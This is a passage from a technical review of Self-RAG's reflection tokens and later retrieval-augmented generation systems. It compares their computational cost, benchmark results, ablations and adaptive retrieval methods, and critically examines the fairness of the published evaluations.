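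The weights can only change which candidates the program keeps, so if none of the five passages contains the answer, no support weight will produce a well-supported sentence that answers the question. A Self-RAG user can adjust the weights by changing a number and running the program again, whereas a model trained by reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of rewards often needs more training to change the balance between them. An essay about a personal experience might call for a high retrieval threshold and a high usefulness weight, and a factual report might call for lower values of both.

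### What the search costs

Writing a candidate for each passage takes more computation than writing one answer. Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* while testing their own method, CRAG, in which a separate small model grades the retrieved passages. On PopQA, Self-RAG took an average of 0.741 seconds per question to generate an answer, compared with 0.363 for plain RAG and 0.512 for CRAG. These figures are rough and exclude retrieval and data processing, including the web searches that CRAG sometimes needs.

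Yan and colleagues also used a formula to estimate computation in trillions of arithmetic operations (TFLOPs). They give 26.5 TFLOPs per token for plain RAG and 26.5 to 132.4 for Self-RAG. The lower figure applies when Self-RAG generates a single continuation, and the upper one is five times as high, which matches the five passages. The "per token" label is probably a mistake, because a model with 7 billion parameters needs roughly two operations per parameter to process one token, or about 0.014 TFLOPs. At that rate, 26.5 TFLOPs would be enough for nearly 1,900 tokens. The ratio between the two systems is more informative than the absolute numbers.

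Doing up to five times the computation took only about twice as long, probably because the candidates don't depend on each other and a graphics processor can work on all of them at once. A server already busy with many users' questions has less spare capacity, so the extra computation would probably cause longer delays or require more hardware.

Long answers take more computation than these measurements suggest, because PopQA needs only a short answer and one round of candidates. With five passages and a beam width of 2, the generator may have to write five candidates for the first sentence of a seven-sentence answer and ten for each of the other six, or 65 sentences in total.

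For generation, Asai and colleagues used only one or two graphics processors with 24 GB of memory each in their tests. Searching needed more memory. They put the amount required to hold the vectors for all of English Wikipedia at 100 GB. Plain RAG needs the same index if it searches the same collection, so this requirement comes from retrieval and not from the reflection tokens.

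## Do models trained with reflection tokens give better answers?

The evidence is mixed. In their own tests in 2023, Asai and colleagues found that Self-RAG answered more accurately than plain RAG with open models on most tasks, and cited its sources far better. A 2024 study compared Self-RAG with a baseline trained on the same data without the tokens. Self-RAG matched or trailed the baseline on most tests with a small model and was usually ahead with a large one, but several other differences between the systems could explain that lead.

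### The original results

Asai and colleagues compared Self-RAG with models that received retrieved passages in their prompts, including Llama 2, ChatGPT and Alpaca (their own version of Llama 2 trained on general instructions). Every system in the table used retrieval. ASQA correctness is the share of expected short answers that appear in the response.

| System | PopQA | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge | Biographies (FactScore) | ASQA correctness | ASQA citation precision | ASQA citation recall |
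|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 81.2 | 30.0 | 66.9 | 67.8 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 31.7 | 70.3 | 71.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 38.2 | 42.5 | 30.0 | 48.0 | 78.0 | 15.2 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned on the same data | 48.7 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 78.2 | 31.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Alpaca 13B | 46.1 | 66.9 | 51.1 | 57.6 | 77.7 | 34.8 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
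| Llama 2 chat 13B | 51.8 | 59.8 | 52.1 | 37.9 | 79.9 | 32.8 | 19.8 | 36.1 |
| ChatGPT | 50.8 | 65.7 | 54.7 | 75.3 | – | 40.7 | 65.1 | 76.6 |

The larger Self-RAG model beat the other open models on the first five tests, though by only 0.3 points on biographies. Alpaca 13B and Llama 2 chat 13B both scored higher than Self-RAG on ASQA correctness, although Asai and colleagues write that Self-RAG was the best open model on all tasks.

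Self-RAG 7B also beat ChatGPT with retrieved passages on PopQA, TriviaQA and PubHealth. On the last two, much of ChatGPT's deficit came from the passages. Without them, it scored 74.3 on TriviaQA, higher than either Self-RAG model, and 70.1 on PubHealth. Unhelpful passages hurt Self-RAG less, but a ChatGPT user could have avoided most of the deficit on these two tests by turning retrieval off.

Self-RAG 7B was about level with ChatGPT in citation precision and 9 points behind it in recall. Both were far ahead of the other open models, whose precision ranged from 2 to 20. Much of that gap is probably due to how the systems produce citations. Self-RAG writes each sentence from a single passage, so software can attach the citation automatically. The fine-tuned Llama 2 had no passages in its training data, so it wasn't trained to cite them.

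Self-RAG had also trained on ASQA's training questions, which gave it an advantage over Alpaca there. Its training data included *Natural Questions* too, so *Optimizing Knowledge Integration in Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Self-Selection* (2025) leaves out Self-RAG's results on that dataset.

The fine-tuned Llama 2 is the fairest baseline in the table because it learned from the same requests and answers. Self-RAG 7B beat it by 6.2 points on PopQA, 9.1 on TriviaQA and 8.1 on PubHealth, but by only 1.5 on ARC-Challenge, so the requests and answers don't explain the whole gain. But Self-RAG's training data contained retrieved passages as well as reflection tokens, and practice at reading passages could have helped without any grading.

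### What each component adds

Asai and colleagues separated these effects with ablations, which remove one component at a time. They used a 7B model trained on 50,000 examples, about a third of the data, and measured correctness on 150 sampled ASQA questions.

| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
| Trained without passages | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
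| Trained without the critic | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| Never searches | 24.7 | 73.0 | – |
| Searches only when the generator writes *yes* | 28.3 | 72.6 | – |
| Uses only the top passage | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| Ranks candidates without the support score | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |

Removing the critic from training lowered the score by 14 points on ASQA, but only 2.9 on PopQA and 1.5 on PubHealth. The model trained without it had no reflection tokens, and its training examples always contained the retriever's top passage, relevant or not. In normal Self-RAG training, the critic picks a passage that supports the answer if it can find one. The drop on ASQA could therefore come partly from worse training passages. It could also come from the model being unable to rank candidates without the tokens.

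The version that uses only the top passage helps to separate these explanations, because with one passage there is little to rank. It scored 28.6 on ASQA, still 10.5 points above the version trained without the critic, so most of the critic's benefit there seems to come from training and not from choosing among candidates. On PopQA, however, Self-RAG with one passage scored 41.8, slightly below the 42.6 of the version without the critic. If that version also read one passage per question, the tokens helped on PopQA only by letting the program choose among several.

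Removing the support score lowered results only slightly, by 1.4 points on PopQA, 0.3 on PubHealth and 1.5 on ASQA. The ASQA test used only 150 questions, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The program still ranked candidates by relevance and usefulness, which may often favour the same sentence as the support score would. Asai and colleagues give no citation scores for this ablation, although the support score should matter most for citations. In a separate experiment, they found that giving the support score more weight improved citation precision.

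Performance on PopQA and citation precision on ASQA also rose markedly as the number of training examples grew to the full set. The fine-tuned Llama 2 did not improve much between 50,000 and 150,000 examples.

### The same data without the tokens

In *RAGLAB*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) came closer to isolating the effect of the tokens. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the public Self-RAG training data and a second copy on the same data with all the special tokens deleted. They used the second copy as the generator for plain RAG and four other retrieval methods. All methods used the same retriever, ColBERT, and the same 2018 snapshot of Wikipedia. They then repeated the experiment with Llama 3 70B.

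They ran ten tests, three of which have not been described yet. 2WikiMultiHopQA, like HotpotQA, has questions that require facts from several articles. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that take several unstated steps of reasoning. The table gives FactScore for biographies, correctness for ASQA, and accuracy for the other tests. Self-RAG retrieved every time in these runs.

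| Test | Plain RAG, 8B | Self-RAG, 8B | Plain RAG, 70B | Self-RAG, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 38.8 | 38.0 | 39.6 | 45.2 |
| TriviaQA | 64.8 | 61.8 | 73.6 | 77.6 |
| HotpotQA | 28.2 | 23.0 | 33.8 | 40.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 18.0 | 18.6 | 28.2 | 38.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 69.2 | 58.6 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| MMLU | 50.8 | 39.2 | 70.6 | 72.8 |
| PubHealth | 66.2 | 67.8 | 75.2 | 79.4 |
| StrategyQA | 58.2 | 48.0 | 63.6 | 68.0 |
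| Biographies | 83.7 | 70.6 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
| ASQA | 23.8 | 32.3 | 27.6 | 46.0 |

With the 8B model, Self-RAG was within two points of plain RAG on three tests and behind by 3 to 13 points on six. It led clearly only on ASQA. With the 70B model, it led on eight tests, tied on ARC-Challenge and was slightly behind on biographies. Zhang and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that the 70B version significantly outperformed the other methods on the ten benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, MMLU and StrategyQA, the 70B baseline did even better without retrieval, scoring 90.4, 73.4 and 70.6.

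Self-RAG 8B did poorly even when Zhang and colleagues ran it and its fine-tuned baseline without any passages, so that neither passage selection nor support grades could affect the answers. It scored 31.4 on TriviaQA and 39.6 on MMLU, while the baseline scored 68.0 and 58.0. The 70B models scored almost the same as each other on TriviaQA, at 76.6 and 76.4. Either training with tokens and passages had damaged the smaller model's ability to answer from its own parameters, or something went wrong in how the software ran it.

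The original Self-RAG also did better than this 8B version on several tests, even though it started from the older and weaker Llama 2 7B. It scored 67.3 versus 58.6 on ARC-Challenge and 72.4 versus 67.8 on PubHealth. Zhang and colleagues went through the training data once and Asai and colleagues three times, so the newer model may not have learned the format as well. Another likely cause of the gap on PopQA (54.9 versus 38.0) is that, for such questions, Asai and colleagues added five passages from a web search engine to those from Wikipedia.

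It is also unclear why the 70B version did so much better. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all of the 8B model's parameters. For the 70B model they used QLoRA, which needs less memory because it compresses the original parameters, leaves them fixed and trains a small set of added ones. This may have preserved more of the model's existing knowledge. Because model size and training method both changed, we can't conclude from these results that reflection tokens work better in larger models.

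Zhang and colleagues say that they deleted the special tokens from the baseline's training data, but they do not say whether they kept the retrieved passages. If they removed the passages too, the baseline was not trained to answer from them, and the experiment has the same weakness as the original comparison with the fine-tuned Llama 2.

### Small samples and long answers

To save computation, Zhang and colleagues used only 500 questions from each dataset, taken in order rather than at random. If two systems each score around 40% on 500 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 6 points. The margin would be somewhat smaller if we accounted for both systems answering the same questions, but that requires the results for individual questions. The 70B model's 6.8-point lead on HotpotQA is barely outside this margin, and its 5.6-point lead on PopQA is within it. The 8B model's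 losses on MMLU and ARC-Challenge are too large to be chance.

Longer responses also have more chances to be counted as accurate on questions with open answers, because a response only has to contain the accepted answer. Zhang and colleagues also report F1, which penalises extra words. It is the harmonic mean of the share of the response's words that match the accepted answer and the share of the accepted answer's words that appear in the response. If the accepted answer is "2016", the response "Season 7 premiered in 2016" counts as accurate, but only one of its five words matches, so its F1 is 2 × (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 + 1), or 0.33.

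Plain RAG had a higher F1 than Self-RAG on PopQA, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA with both sizes of model. On HotpotQA, for example, the 70B version of Self-RAG had the higher accuracy but an F1 of 26.0, compared with 44.0 for plain RAG. Self-RAG's answers were probably longer, which lowers F1 even when an answer is correct. The prompts encouraged this difference, because plain RAG's prompt asked for a succinct answer while Self-RAG's contained only the task and the question.

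The runs without passages show roughly how much of Self-RAG's lead comes from something other than grading evidence. On PopQA, the 70B Self-RAG model beat its baseline by 4.4 points when neither model had passages and by 5.6 when both did, so most of that lead does not come from grading evidence. With passages, the lead grew from 3.0 points to 6.8 on HotpotQA and from 0.2 to 4.0 on TriviaQA, so Self-RAG seems to have used the passages better than the baseline on those two datasets.

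The prompts may also have inflated Self-RAG's lead on ASQA, which calls for long answers. Plain RAG was told to be succinct, and it scored lower with passages than the same model did without them. Self-RAG could write up to seven sentences, each drawing on a different passage if necessary. Zhang and colleagues report only correctness for ASQA, so their comparison doesn't test the citation scores, which were Self-RAG's most impressive result in 2023.

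Self-RAG also used more computation. For most tests, the retriever supplied ten passages, so Self-RAG could choose among ten candidates while plain RAG wrote one answer. Drawing several answers from an ordinary model and taking the most common one can also improve accuracy. Neither Asai and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues ran the fairer test of giving plain RAG ten attempts as well.

### Later reruns

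Later papers include Self-RAG as a baseline, usually to show that a newer method beats it. *Optimizing Retrieval for RAG via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the gains in reproductions of Self-RAG, including its own, as "inconsistent". It lists results for three base models:

| Base model | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.8 | 72.4 | 74.9 |
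| Llama 3 8B | 56.4 | 67.8 | 58.0 |

Only the Mistral row adds new evidence, because the first row repeats the original results and the last matches results from Zhang and colleagues. With Mistral, Self-RAG did much better on ARC-Challenge, about the same on PubHealth and slightly worse on TriviaQA.

The original 7B model did fairly well in *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, which tests whether systems can complete facts such as where a person studied. On the MALT dataset, 54.2% of Self-RAG's answers exactly matched the reference, compared with 37.1% for RECOMP, which condenses the passages before passing them to the generator. The paper's own method scored 58.6% with an ordinary Llama 2 7B chat model and no fine-tuning, but it also used GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, to summarise the passages and searched using several phrasings of each relation.

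The same paper divides another dataset, WikiData5M, by how often the two entities in a fact appear together in a sentence. Self-RAG and the new method with Llama 2 7B both scored 60.8% on the most frequent pairs. On pairs of medium frequency, Self-RAG scored 52.6% and the new method 63.8%. On the rarest pairs, Self-RAG scored 43.0% and the new method 52.8%. The new method's searching and summarising seem to have helped with all but the most frequent pairs.

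*AdaGATE* (2026) reports almost no difference in accuracy between basic RAG and a baseline labelled Self-RAG on questions that require several facts. In three settings, the Self-RAG baseline scored 60.5%, 49.0% and 59.0%, and basic RAG scored 58.5%, 47.5% and 59.5%.

### Does the retrieval token save searches without losing accuracy?

Asai and colleagues' ablation gives reason to doubt the generator's own decisions about when to search. On PopQA, the system scored 45.5 with the usual threshold of 0.2, 28.3 when it searched only if the generator wrote *yes*, and 24.7 when it never searched. PopQA's questions all concern obscure subjects, so the system should search for nearly all of them. The generator wrote *yes* too rarely, and the low threshold made up for this.

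Zhang and colleagues tested the threshold of 0.2 against always and never searching:

| Test | 8B always | 8B threshold | 8B never | 70B always | 70B threshold | 70B never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 38.0 | 35.6 | 14.8 | 45.2 | 48.8 | 30.0 |
| TriviaQA | 61.8 | 56.4 | 31.4 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 76.6 |
| PubHealth | 67.8 | 67.8 | 68.4 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 80.4 |
| Biographies | 70.6 | 67.0 | 29.0 | 84.0 | 77.1 | 65.0 |
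| ASQA | 32.3 | 23.6 | 7.6 | 46.0 | 39.8 | 30.0 |

The 8B model usually did worse with the threshold than when it always searched. For the 70B model, the threshold made little difference to most short answers and helped somewhat on PopQA, but it lowered scores on biographies and ASQA by 6 to 7 points. Long answers require a new decision before each sentence, which gives the model more chances to skip a necessary search. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many searches the threshold avoided, so it's unclear whether avoiding them justified the lost accuracy.

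Other researchers use the model's uncertainty to decide when to retrieve, which needs no special tokens. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) compared eight recently published methods and 27 measures of uncertainty using Llama 3.1 8B, but did not test Self-RAG. One of the measures, mean entropy, is low when the model puts most of its probability on one next token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

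On TriviaQA, this measure led to 0.30 searches per question and an accuracy of 65.0%, compared with 61.0% for always searching and 63.6% for never searching. DRAGIN, the most accurate method, reached 66.6% but needed about two searches and four model calls per question. Simple measures were less useful on questions that combine several facts. On HotpotQA, they triggered a search for at least 90% of questions and scored about the same as always searching. IRCoT, which alternates reasoning steps with searches, did better there, at 43.8% compared with 41.0%.

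Self-RAG's retrieval labels don't depend on whether the generator already knows the answer. *Retrieval as a Decision* (Wang, Wei and Ling, 2025) fills this gap by measuring uncertainty. A model wrote the start of an answer without passages, and searched only if its token probabilities showed enough uncertainty. This matched or beat always searching on five datasets, including PopQA, TriviaQA and ASQA, with 70–90% fewer searches.

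Only a developer who can retrain a model can add reflection tokens to it. Zhang and colleagues left Self-RAG out of their GPT-3.5 experiment for this reason, and today's closed models present the same obstacle. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) instead asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 for a provisional answer and a confidence rating. Their program searched a small document collection only when the rating was below a threshold, and then asked for a new answer.

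Over six datasets, the confidence rule gave an average F1 of 0.483, compared with 0.467 for always searching and 0.401 for never searching. It used 20.4% fewer passages than always searching but 28.2% more tokens, because of the extra request for a rating. Self-RAG's retrieval token would add almost no computation, since the program reads its probability directly. Among 18 combinations of model and dataset, the confidence rule was better than always searching by a statistically significant margin in two and worse by such a margin in one.

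The models used the confidence scale very differently. With its threshold, GPT-5.5 triggered a search for at least 95.8% of the questions in every dataset, while Gemini triggered one for only 19.0% of the TriviaQA questions. Confidence was somewhat useful for deciding when to search, since choosing the same number of questions at random gave a lower F1 of 0.459. Picking the better of the searched and unsearched answers in hindsight would have given 0.523, so even current models have considerable room to improve at deciding when to search.

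## How have later systems changed the tokens and the way they are learned?

Versions of Self-RAG for medicine and for questions that need several facts kept all four types of token but changed the training data. A system for questions about images kept only the retrieval and relevance tokens. OpenScholar, which answers scientific questions, uses written comments instead of tokens. Most search agents trained by reinforcement learning have no explicit grades, although Reflective RAG brought them back in a new form in 2026.

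The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes Self-RAG as an early step towards agentic retrieval, in which the language model controls the search. On this view, the tokens mattered less than the two abilities they introduced, searching selectively and evaluating the results. Later systems also let the model decide how to search, for instance by rewriting its queries.

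### New labels for medical questions

The original Self-RAG does not transfer well to medicine. Jeong, Sohn and colleagues (2024) found in *Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* that it answered medical exam questions less accurately than Llama 2 did without retrieval. Their version, Self-BioRAG, keeps the tokens and the default weights but replaces almost everything else.

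For Self-BioRAG, the researchers collected about 122,000 biomedical requests with answers, including about 19,000 that a language model generated for the project. GPT-4 labelled a sample of 5,000, and the researchers trained a new critic on those labels because the original critic agreed with GPT-4 less often on medical text. The new critic then labelled the whole collection. The researchers discarded examples where it wrote an undefined token, such as "Continue Generation", which left 84,728. They then continued training Self-RAG's own generator on these examples, because this worked better than starting again from Llama 2.

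They also replaced the retriever with MedCPT, which was trained on 255 million pairs of queries and articles from the search logs of PubMed, a database of medical research. MedCPT searched PubMed abstracts, full articles, clinical guidelines and 18 medical textbooks. The table gives the accuracy of 7B models on three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| System | MedQA | MedMCQA | MMLU medical subjects | Average |
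|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no retrieval | 35.2 | 36.3 | 46.3 | 39.3 |
| Plain RAG | 36.2 | 38.3 | 47.7 | 40.7 |
| Self-RAG | 31.2 | 36.5 | 45.7 | 37.8 |
| Self-BioRAG | 43.6 | 42.1 | 53.9 | 46.5 |

The baselines had some disadvantages. Plain RAG could fit only one passage in its prompt, while Self-BioRAG could choose among ten. Self-RAG searched Wikipedia. When Jeong and colleagues gave it the biomedical documents instead, its score on the MMLU subjects rose to about 48, closing roughly a quarter of the gap to Self-BioRAG.

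The reflection tokens contributed little to the improvement. When Jeong and colleagues removed components one after another, the average score fell by 7.3 points, of which the tokens accounted for 1.3. The score dropped from 46.5 to 45.2 without the tokens, then to 43.6 with Wikipedia as the source, and to 42.1 with a general-purpose retriever. Removing the biomedical training data lowered it by another 2.9 points, to 39.2.

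The retrieval token had mixed results. With the usual threshold of 0.2, Self-BioRAG searched for only 8–12% of the questions, yet its average score was slightly higher than when it always searched (46.5 compared with 46.2). But on MedMCQA, it scored 47.2 when it always searched and 42.1 when it used the token, so it skipped many searches that would have helped. On PubMedQA, which supplies the necessary passage with each question, it searched unnecessarily. It scored 54.6, below Llama 2's 56.0, which Jeong and colleagues attribute to noise from the ten extra passages it fetched.

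For long answers, they measured only how closely the wording and meaning matched reference answers. They acknowledge that these scores don't measure how much of an answer the model made up. The results therefore don't show whether medical training improved the support token's effect on long answers.

### Several passages at once

In Self-RAG, a sentence that correctly combines two passages can't be graded as fully supported. *OPEN-RAG* (Islam, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by having the generator read and grade passages in groups. For a question that needs two facts, each candidate answer draws on a pair of passages, and the generator grades the pair with one relevance token and one support token.

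They kept Self-RAG's training data and added 28,000 examples built from 16,000 HotpotQA training questions. Each of these questions comes with ten passages, and HotpotQA's annotations identify the ones needed for the answer. Many of the others are distractors, which look relevant but don't help. The annotations made it possible to assign the labels by rule:

- A group is *relevant* if at least one of its passages is relevant.
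- The answer is *fully supported* if every passage in a relevant group is itself relevant, and otherwise *partially supported*. (The paper's wording refers to the retrieval token here, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose the question is where the director of a certain film was born. A pair of articles, one on the film and one on its director, is labeled *relevant* and *fully supported*. If the second article is about a different director, the pair is still *relevant*, but the answer is only *partially supported*. Such pairs train the generator to detect when half of its evidence is missing.

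The rule relies on HotpotQA's annotators having marked the right passages for a known correct answer, and never compares the answer with the text of the passages. It also never produces *no support*, so the generator depends on Self-RAG's older examples for that label.

Islam and colleagues also turned the network into a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parts for each input. In every layer, they made eight experts from the block that processes each token's vector separately. The experts share the block's original parameters, which stay fixed, and each has a small trained add-on. A router scores the experts and activates the two with the highest scores. This raises the total from 6.74 to 7.81 billion parameters, of which 7.01 billion are active at a time.

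The next table shows how often the answer exactly matched the accepted one. MuSiQue is a test whose questions chain several simpler questions together.

| System | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B | 40.2 | 22.1 | 24.6 |
| Open-RAG 7B | 63.3 | 41.6 | 51.5 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 44.2 | 22.2 | 17.7 |
| Open-RAG 13B | 66.2 | 46.0 | 60.7 |
| ChatGPT with retrieval | 55.3 | 31.2 | 44.7 |

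Almost all of the improvement came from the training data. A version of Open-RAG 7B without the mixture of experts beat Self-RAG by 21.7 points on HotpotQA and 17.9 on MuSiQue, and the experts added another 1.4 and 1.6 points. On questions that need only one fact, the complete system led by only 3.4 points on PopQA and 0.2 on TriviaQA.

Open-RAG, unlike Self-RAG, was trained on HotpotQA questions, so the HotpotQA comparison is uneven. The gains on the other two tests are more convincing because neither test supplied training data. In all three, however, the retriever only had to pick from a short list of candidate passages, which is much easier than searching all of Wikipedia. It is also unclear how much the tokens contributed, since practice at reading passages in groups could have helped on its own.

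RQ-RAG, another 2024 system, gives some reason to suspect that it did. *Plan\*RAG* (2024) describes it as a version of Llama 2 with control tokens for rewriting a query, splitting it into parts or clarifying an ambiguity. These tokens direct the search and don't grade anything. RQ-RAG picks its final answer by how probable the text is, how confident the model is, or a combination of methods. In the results that Islam and colleagues list, it matched Open-RAG 7B on HotpotQA (62.6) and MuSiQue (41.7) but trailed on 2WikiMultiHopQA (44.8). The comparison is approximate because RQ-RAG used a proprietary retriever.

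### Confidence instead of a retrieval token

Self-RAG's retrieval labels ignore what the generator already knows. Open-RAG still learns the retrieval token but can decide whether to search in another way. The program adds the *no retrieval* token to the question, which makes the generator answer from its own parameters, and measures how confident that answer is. Islam and colleagues tried two measures:

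f_min = minᵢ p(oᵢ | q, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁)

f_mean = (∏ᵢ p(oᵢ | q, o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁))^(1/m)

Here q is the question with the *no retrieval* token attached, oᵢ is the answer's i-th token and m is the number of tokens in the answer. The first measure is the lowest token probability, and the second is the geometric mean of all the token probabilities. The program searches if the chosen measure is below a threshold γ.

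If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, f_min is 0.3 and f_mean is the cube root of 0.216, or 0.6. With γ at 0.5, the program would search under the first measure but not the second. A single low-probability token can be harmless, as when the probability is split between two ways of phrasing the same fact, or it can be a year that the whole answer depends on.

On PopQA, PubHealth and TriviaQA, both measures gave better accuracy than the retrieval token's probability for the same number of searches. Accuracy rose consistently with f_mean but not with the retrieval token's probability. On PubHealth, the best threshold beat always searching by about one point. However, the generator has to write an entire answer before the program can decide whether to search, and that answer is wasted whenever it does. This method didn't affect the scores in the table above, because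 Open-RAG always searched in those tests.

### Questions about images

*Augmenting Multimodal LLMs with Self-Reflective Tokens for Knowledge-based Visual Question Answering* (Cocchi, Moratelli and colleagues, 2024) brought reflection tokens to models that read images as well as text. Its system, ReflectiVA, answers questions that can't be answered from the picture alone, such as "Who designed this palace?"

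ReflectiVA first generates either a token for searching or one for not searching. If it searches, the retriever uses the picture to find Wikipedia pages, five by default. The model then labels every passage on those pages as relevant or not relevant, and writes one answer from all the relevant passages. It has no support or usefulness tokens, so it never grades its answer. ReflectiVA uses relevance to filter out passages, whereas Self-RAG normally uses it as part of a score.

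Training took two stages. GPT-4 used written descriptions of the picture to label passages from the correct Wikipedia page by whether they could answer the question. Cocchi and colleagues trained a first model on these labels, then used it to label passages for the final model. For each question, they took the passage that the first model scored as most likely to be relevant, an irrelevant passage from the same page and another from a different page. The irrelevant passage from the same page is harder to reject because it describes the right building without answering the question.

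The two tests below both require outside knowledge. The scores are accuracy.

| Version of ReflectiVA | Encyclopedic-VQA | InfoSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 35.5 | 40.1 |
| Always searches | 35.3 | 40.0 |
| Uses Contriever's top two passages | 29.3 | 29.9 |
| Uses random passages from the pages found | 23.6 | 31.4 |
| Never searches | 21.3 | 16.4 |

The relevance tokens beat Contriever by 6 and 10 points. This is a fairer comparison than the drop with random passages, which Cocchi and colleagues stress, because nobody would build a system that picks passages at random. The results are better evidence for the relevance token than for the retrieval token, which made almost no difference here because nearly every question needed a search.

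The filter is far from perfect. On InfoSeek, increasing the number of pages from 5 to 20 raised the chance that the right page was among them from 77.6% to 86.4%, but accuracy fell from 40.1 to 30.9, evidently because the model accepted too many misleading passages.

### Written comments instead of tokens

A program can learn from a fixed grade that a sentence has poor support, but not how to repair it. A year after Self-RAG, its lead author tried comments in ordinary language. In *OpenScholar*, Asai, He and colleagues (2024) built a system that answers research questions from a collection of 45 million scientific papers. Ai2 announced in *Now in Nature* (2026) that *Nature* had accepted the work.

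OpenScholar drafts a complete answer with citations and then writes up to three comments on the draft. For example, it might note that the answer covers results from only one type of task and should include others. If material is missing, the model also writes a search query, and the system fetches more passages. The model revises the answer for each comment in turn. Finally, it checks whether statements that need citations are adequately supported, and adds any missing citations. This process lets OpenScholar reorganise an answer or fill a gap, whereas Self-RAG can only pick the best of several sentences.

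Comments also have a disadvantage. Unlike a support token, a sentence of criticism provides no probability that a program could use to rank candidates.

Asai, He and colleagues used 100 computer science questions to test the effect of removing the comments. They scored correctness against lists of points that experts wanted in an answer. Citation F1 combines citation precision and recall.

| Version | GPT-4o: correctness | GPT-4o: citation F1 | 8B model: correctness | 8B model: citation F1 |
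|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 57.7 | 39.5 | 51.3 | 47.9 |
| Without comments | 55.1 | 31.0 | 51.1 | 50.2 |
| Without the final citation check | 55.6 | 30.6 | 49.3 | 44.0 |
| Without reranking | 52.4 | 22.9 | 49.6 | 28.2 |

The comments clearly helped GPT-4o, but made no real difference to the 8B model's correctness and slightly lowered its citation score. Asai, He and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from criticising themselves. Another possible reason is that the 8B model had already learned most of what the comments would add. The researchers had trained it on answers that a 70B model produced by the same procedure of commenting and revising, partly so that it could write good answers without the procedure.

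Revision can also make an answer worse. When the team produced this training data, the judge model rated the first draft above the final version about 20% of the time, because revision had introduced repetition or changed too much. Citations depended most on the reranking step, in which a separate 340-million-parameter model scores each passage for relevance. The whole procedure cost about 5 cents per question with GPT-4o, compared with 1 cent for plain RAG on the same collection.

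### Search agents without grades

Since 2025, much of the research on models that search has used reinforcement learning. The model writes reasoning and a query, software inserts the results, and this repeats until the model answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective RAG*, point out that Search-R1, R1-Searcher and ReSearch base their rewards only on whether the final answer is correct and the output has the right format. These systems therefore don't need GPT-4 or a critic to label passages.

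These agents also have no trained equivalent of the relevance or support token. An agent's reasoning may include a comment that a passage looks unhelpful, but training never checks that comment, and software can't easily use it as a score. The reward gives little information about individual searches. If an agent makes three searches and then answers correctly, training reinforces all three, even if the second found nothing.

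Some later methods give more detailed rewards. MT-PPO rewards individual turns as well as the final answer. StepSearch rewards a search for finding new information and penalises it for repeating what the agent already had. The s3 method trains only the part that searches and rewards it for improving on plain RAG. All three make these assessments during training, which may help the finished agent search better, but the agent doesn't give users grades for its evidence that they could inspect.

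### Reflective RAG: grades that guide the search

Reflective RAG, by Wu and colleagues, puts explicit grades back into such an agent. After each search, it labels the result *useful*, *redundant* or *confusing*. The labels are ordinary words in a marked part of the output, so they don't need new vocabulary items. They describe only the passage, and there is no support token to grade the answer.

The labels come from the model's own probabilities. Wu and colleagues had the base model, Qwen2.5, answer training questions by searching, and kept only the attempts that ended in the correct answer. For each search, they then measured how much the retrieved text had helped:

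Δₜ = log PPL(A | τ without oₜ) − log PPL(A | τ)

- A is the correct answer, and τ is the record of the attempt, including its reasoning and search results.
- oₜ is the text that search number t retrieved.
- PPL is perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text surprising. Its logarithm is the average of −log p over the answer's tokens, where p is each token's probability.

Suppose the correct answer is a single token, with probability 0.5 when the retrieved text is present and 0.2 when it is missing. The negative logarithms are 0.69 and 1.61, so Δ is 0.92 and the text helped. A negative Δ means the text made the correct answer less likely.

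The top half of the positive values are labeled *useful*, and the bottom half of the negative values are labeled *confusing*. The lowest quarter of the positive values and the highest quarter of the negative values, which are closest to zero, are labeled *redundant*. The paper doesn't explain which label the remaining quarter of each group receives. After correcting a label, Wu and colleagues had the model rewrite the rest of the attempt to match it, for example by ignoring a confusing passage and searching again. They used about 22,000 of these corrected attempts as fine-tuning data.

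Unlike Self-RAG's relevance token, this grade records how a passage changed the model's chance of giving the known correct answer, so it is closer to a measure of how much the model relies on the passage. If a passage states the answer but the model could already answer correctly without it, the label may well be *redundant*, whereas Self-RAG's critic should label that passage *relevant*.

The next stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. Answer correctness makes up 80% of the reward and format 20%. The labels affect training through a rule that forces the model to search or reason further if it tries to answer when the latest result is labeled *confusing*. The same rule applies when the finished system is in use.

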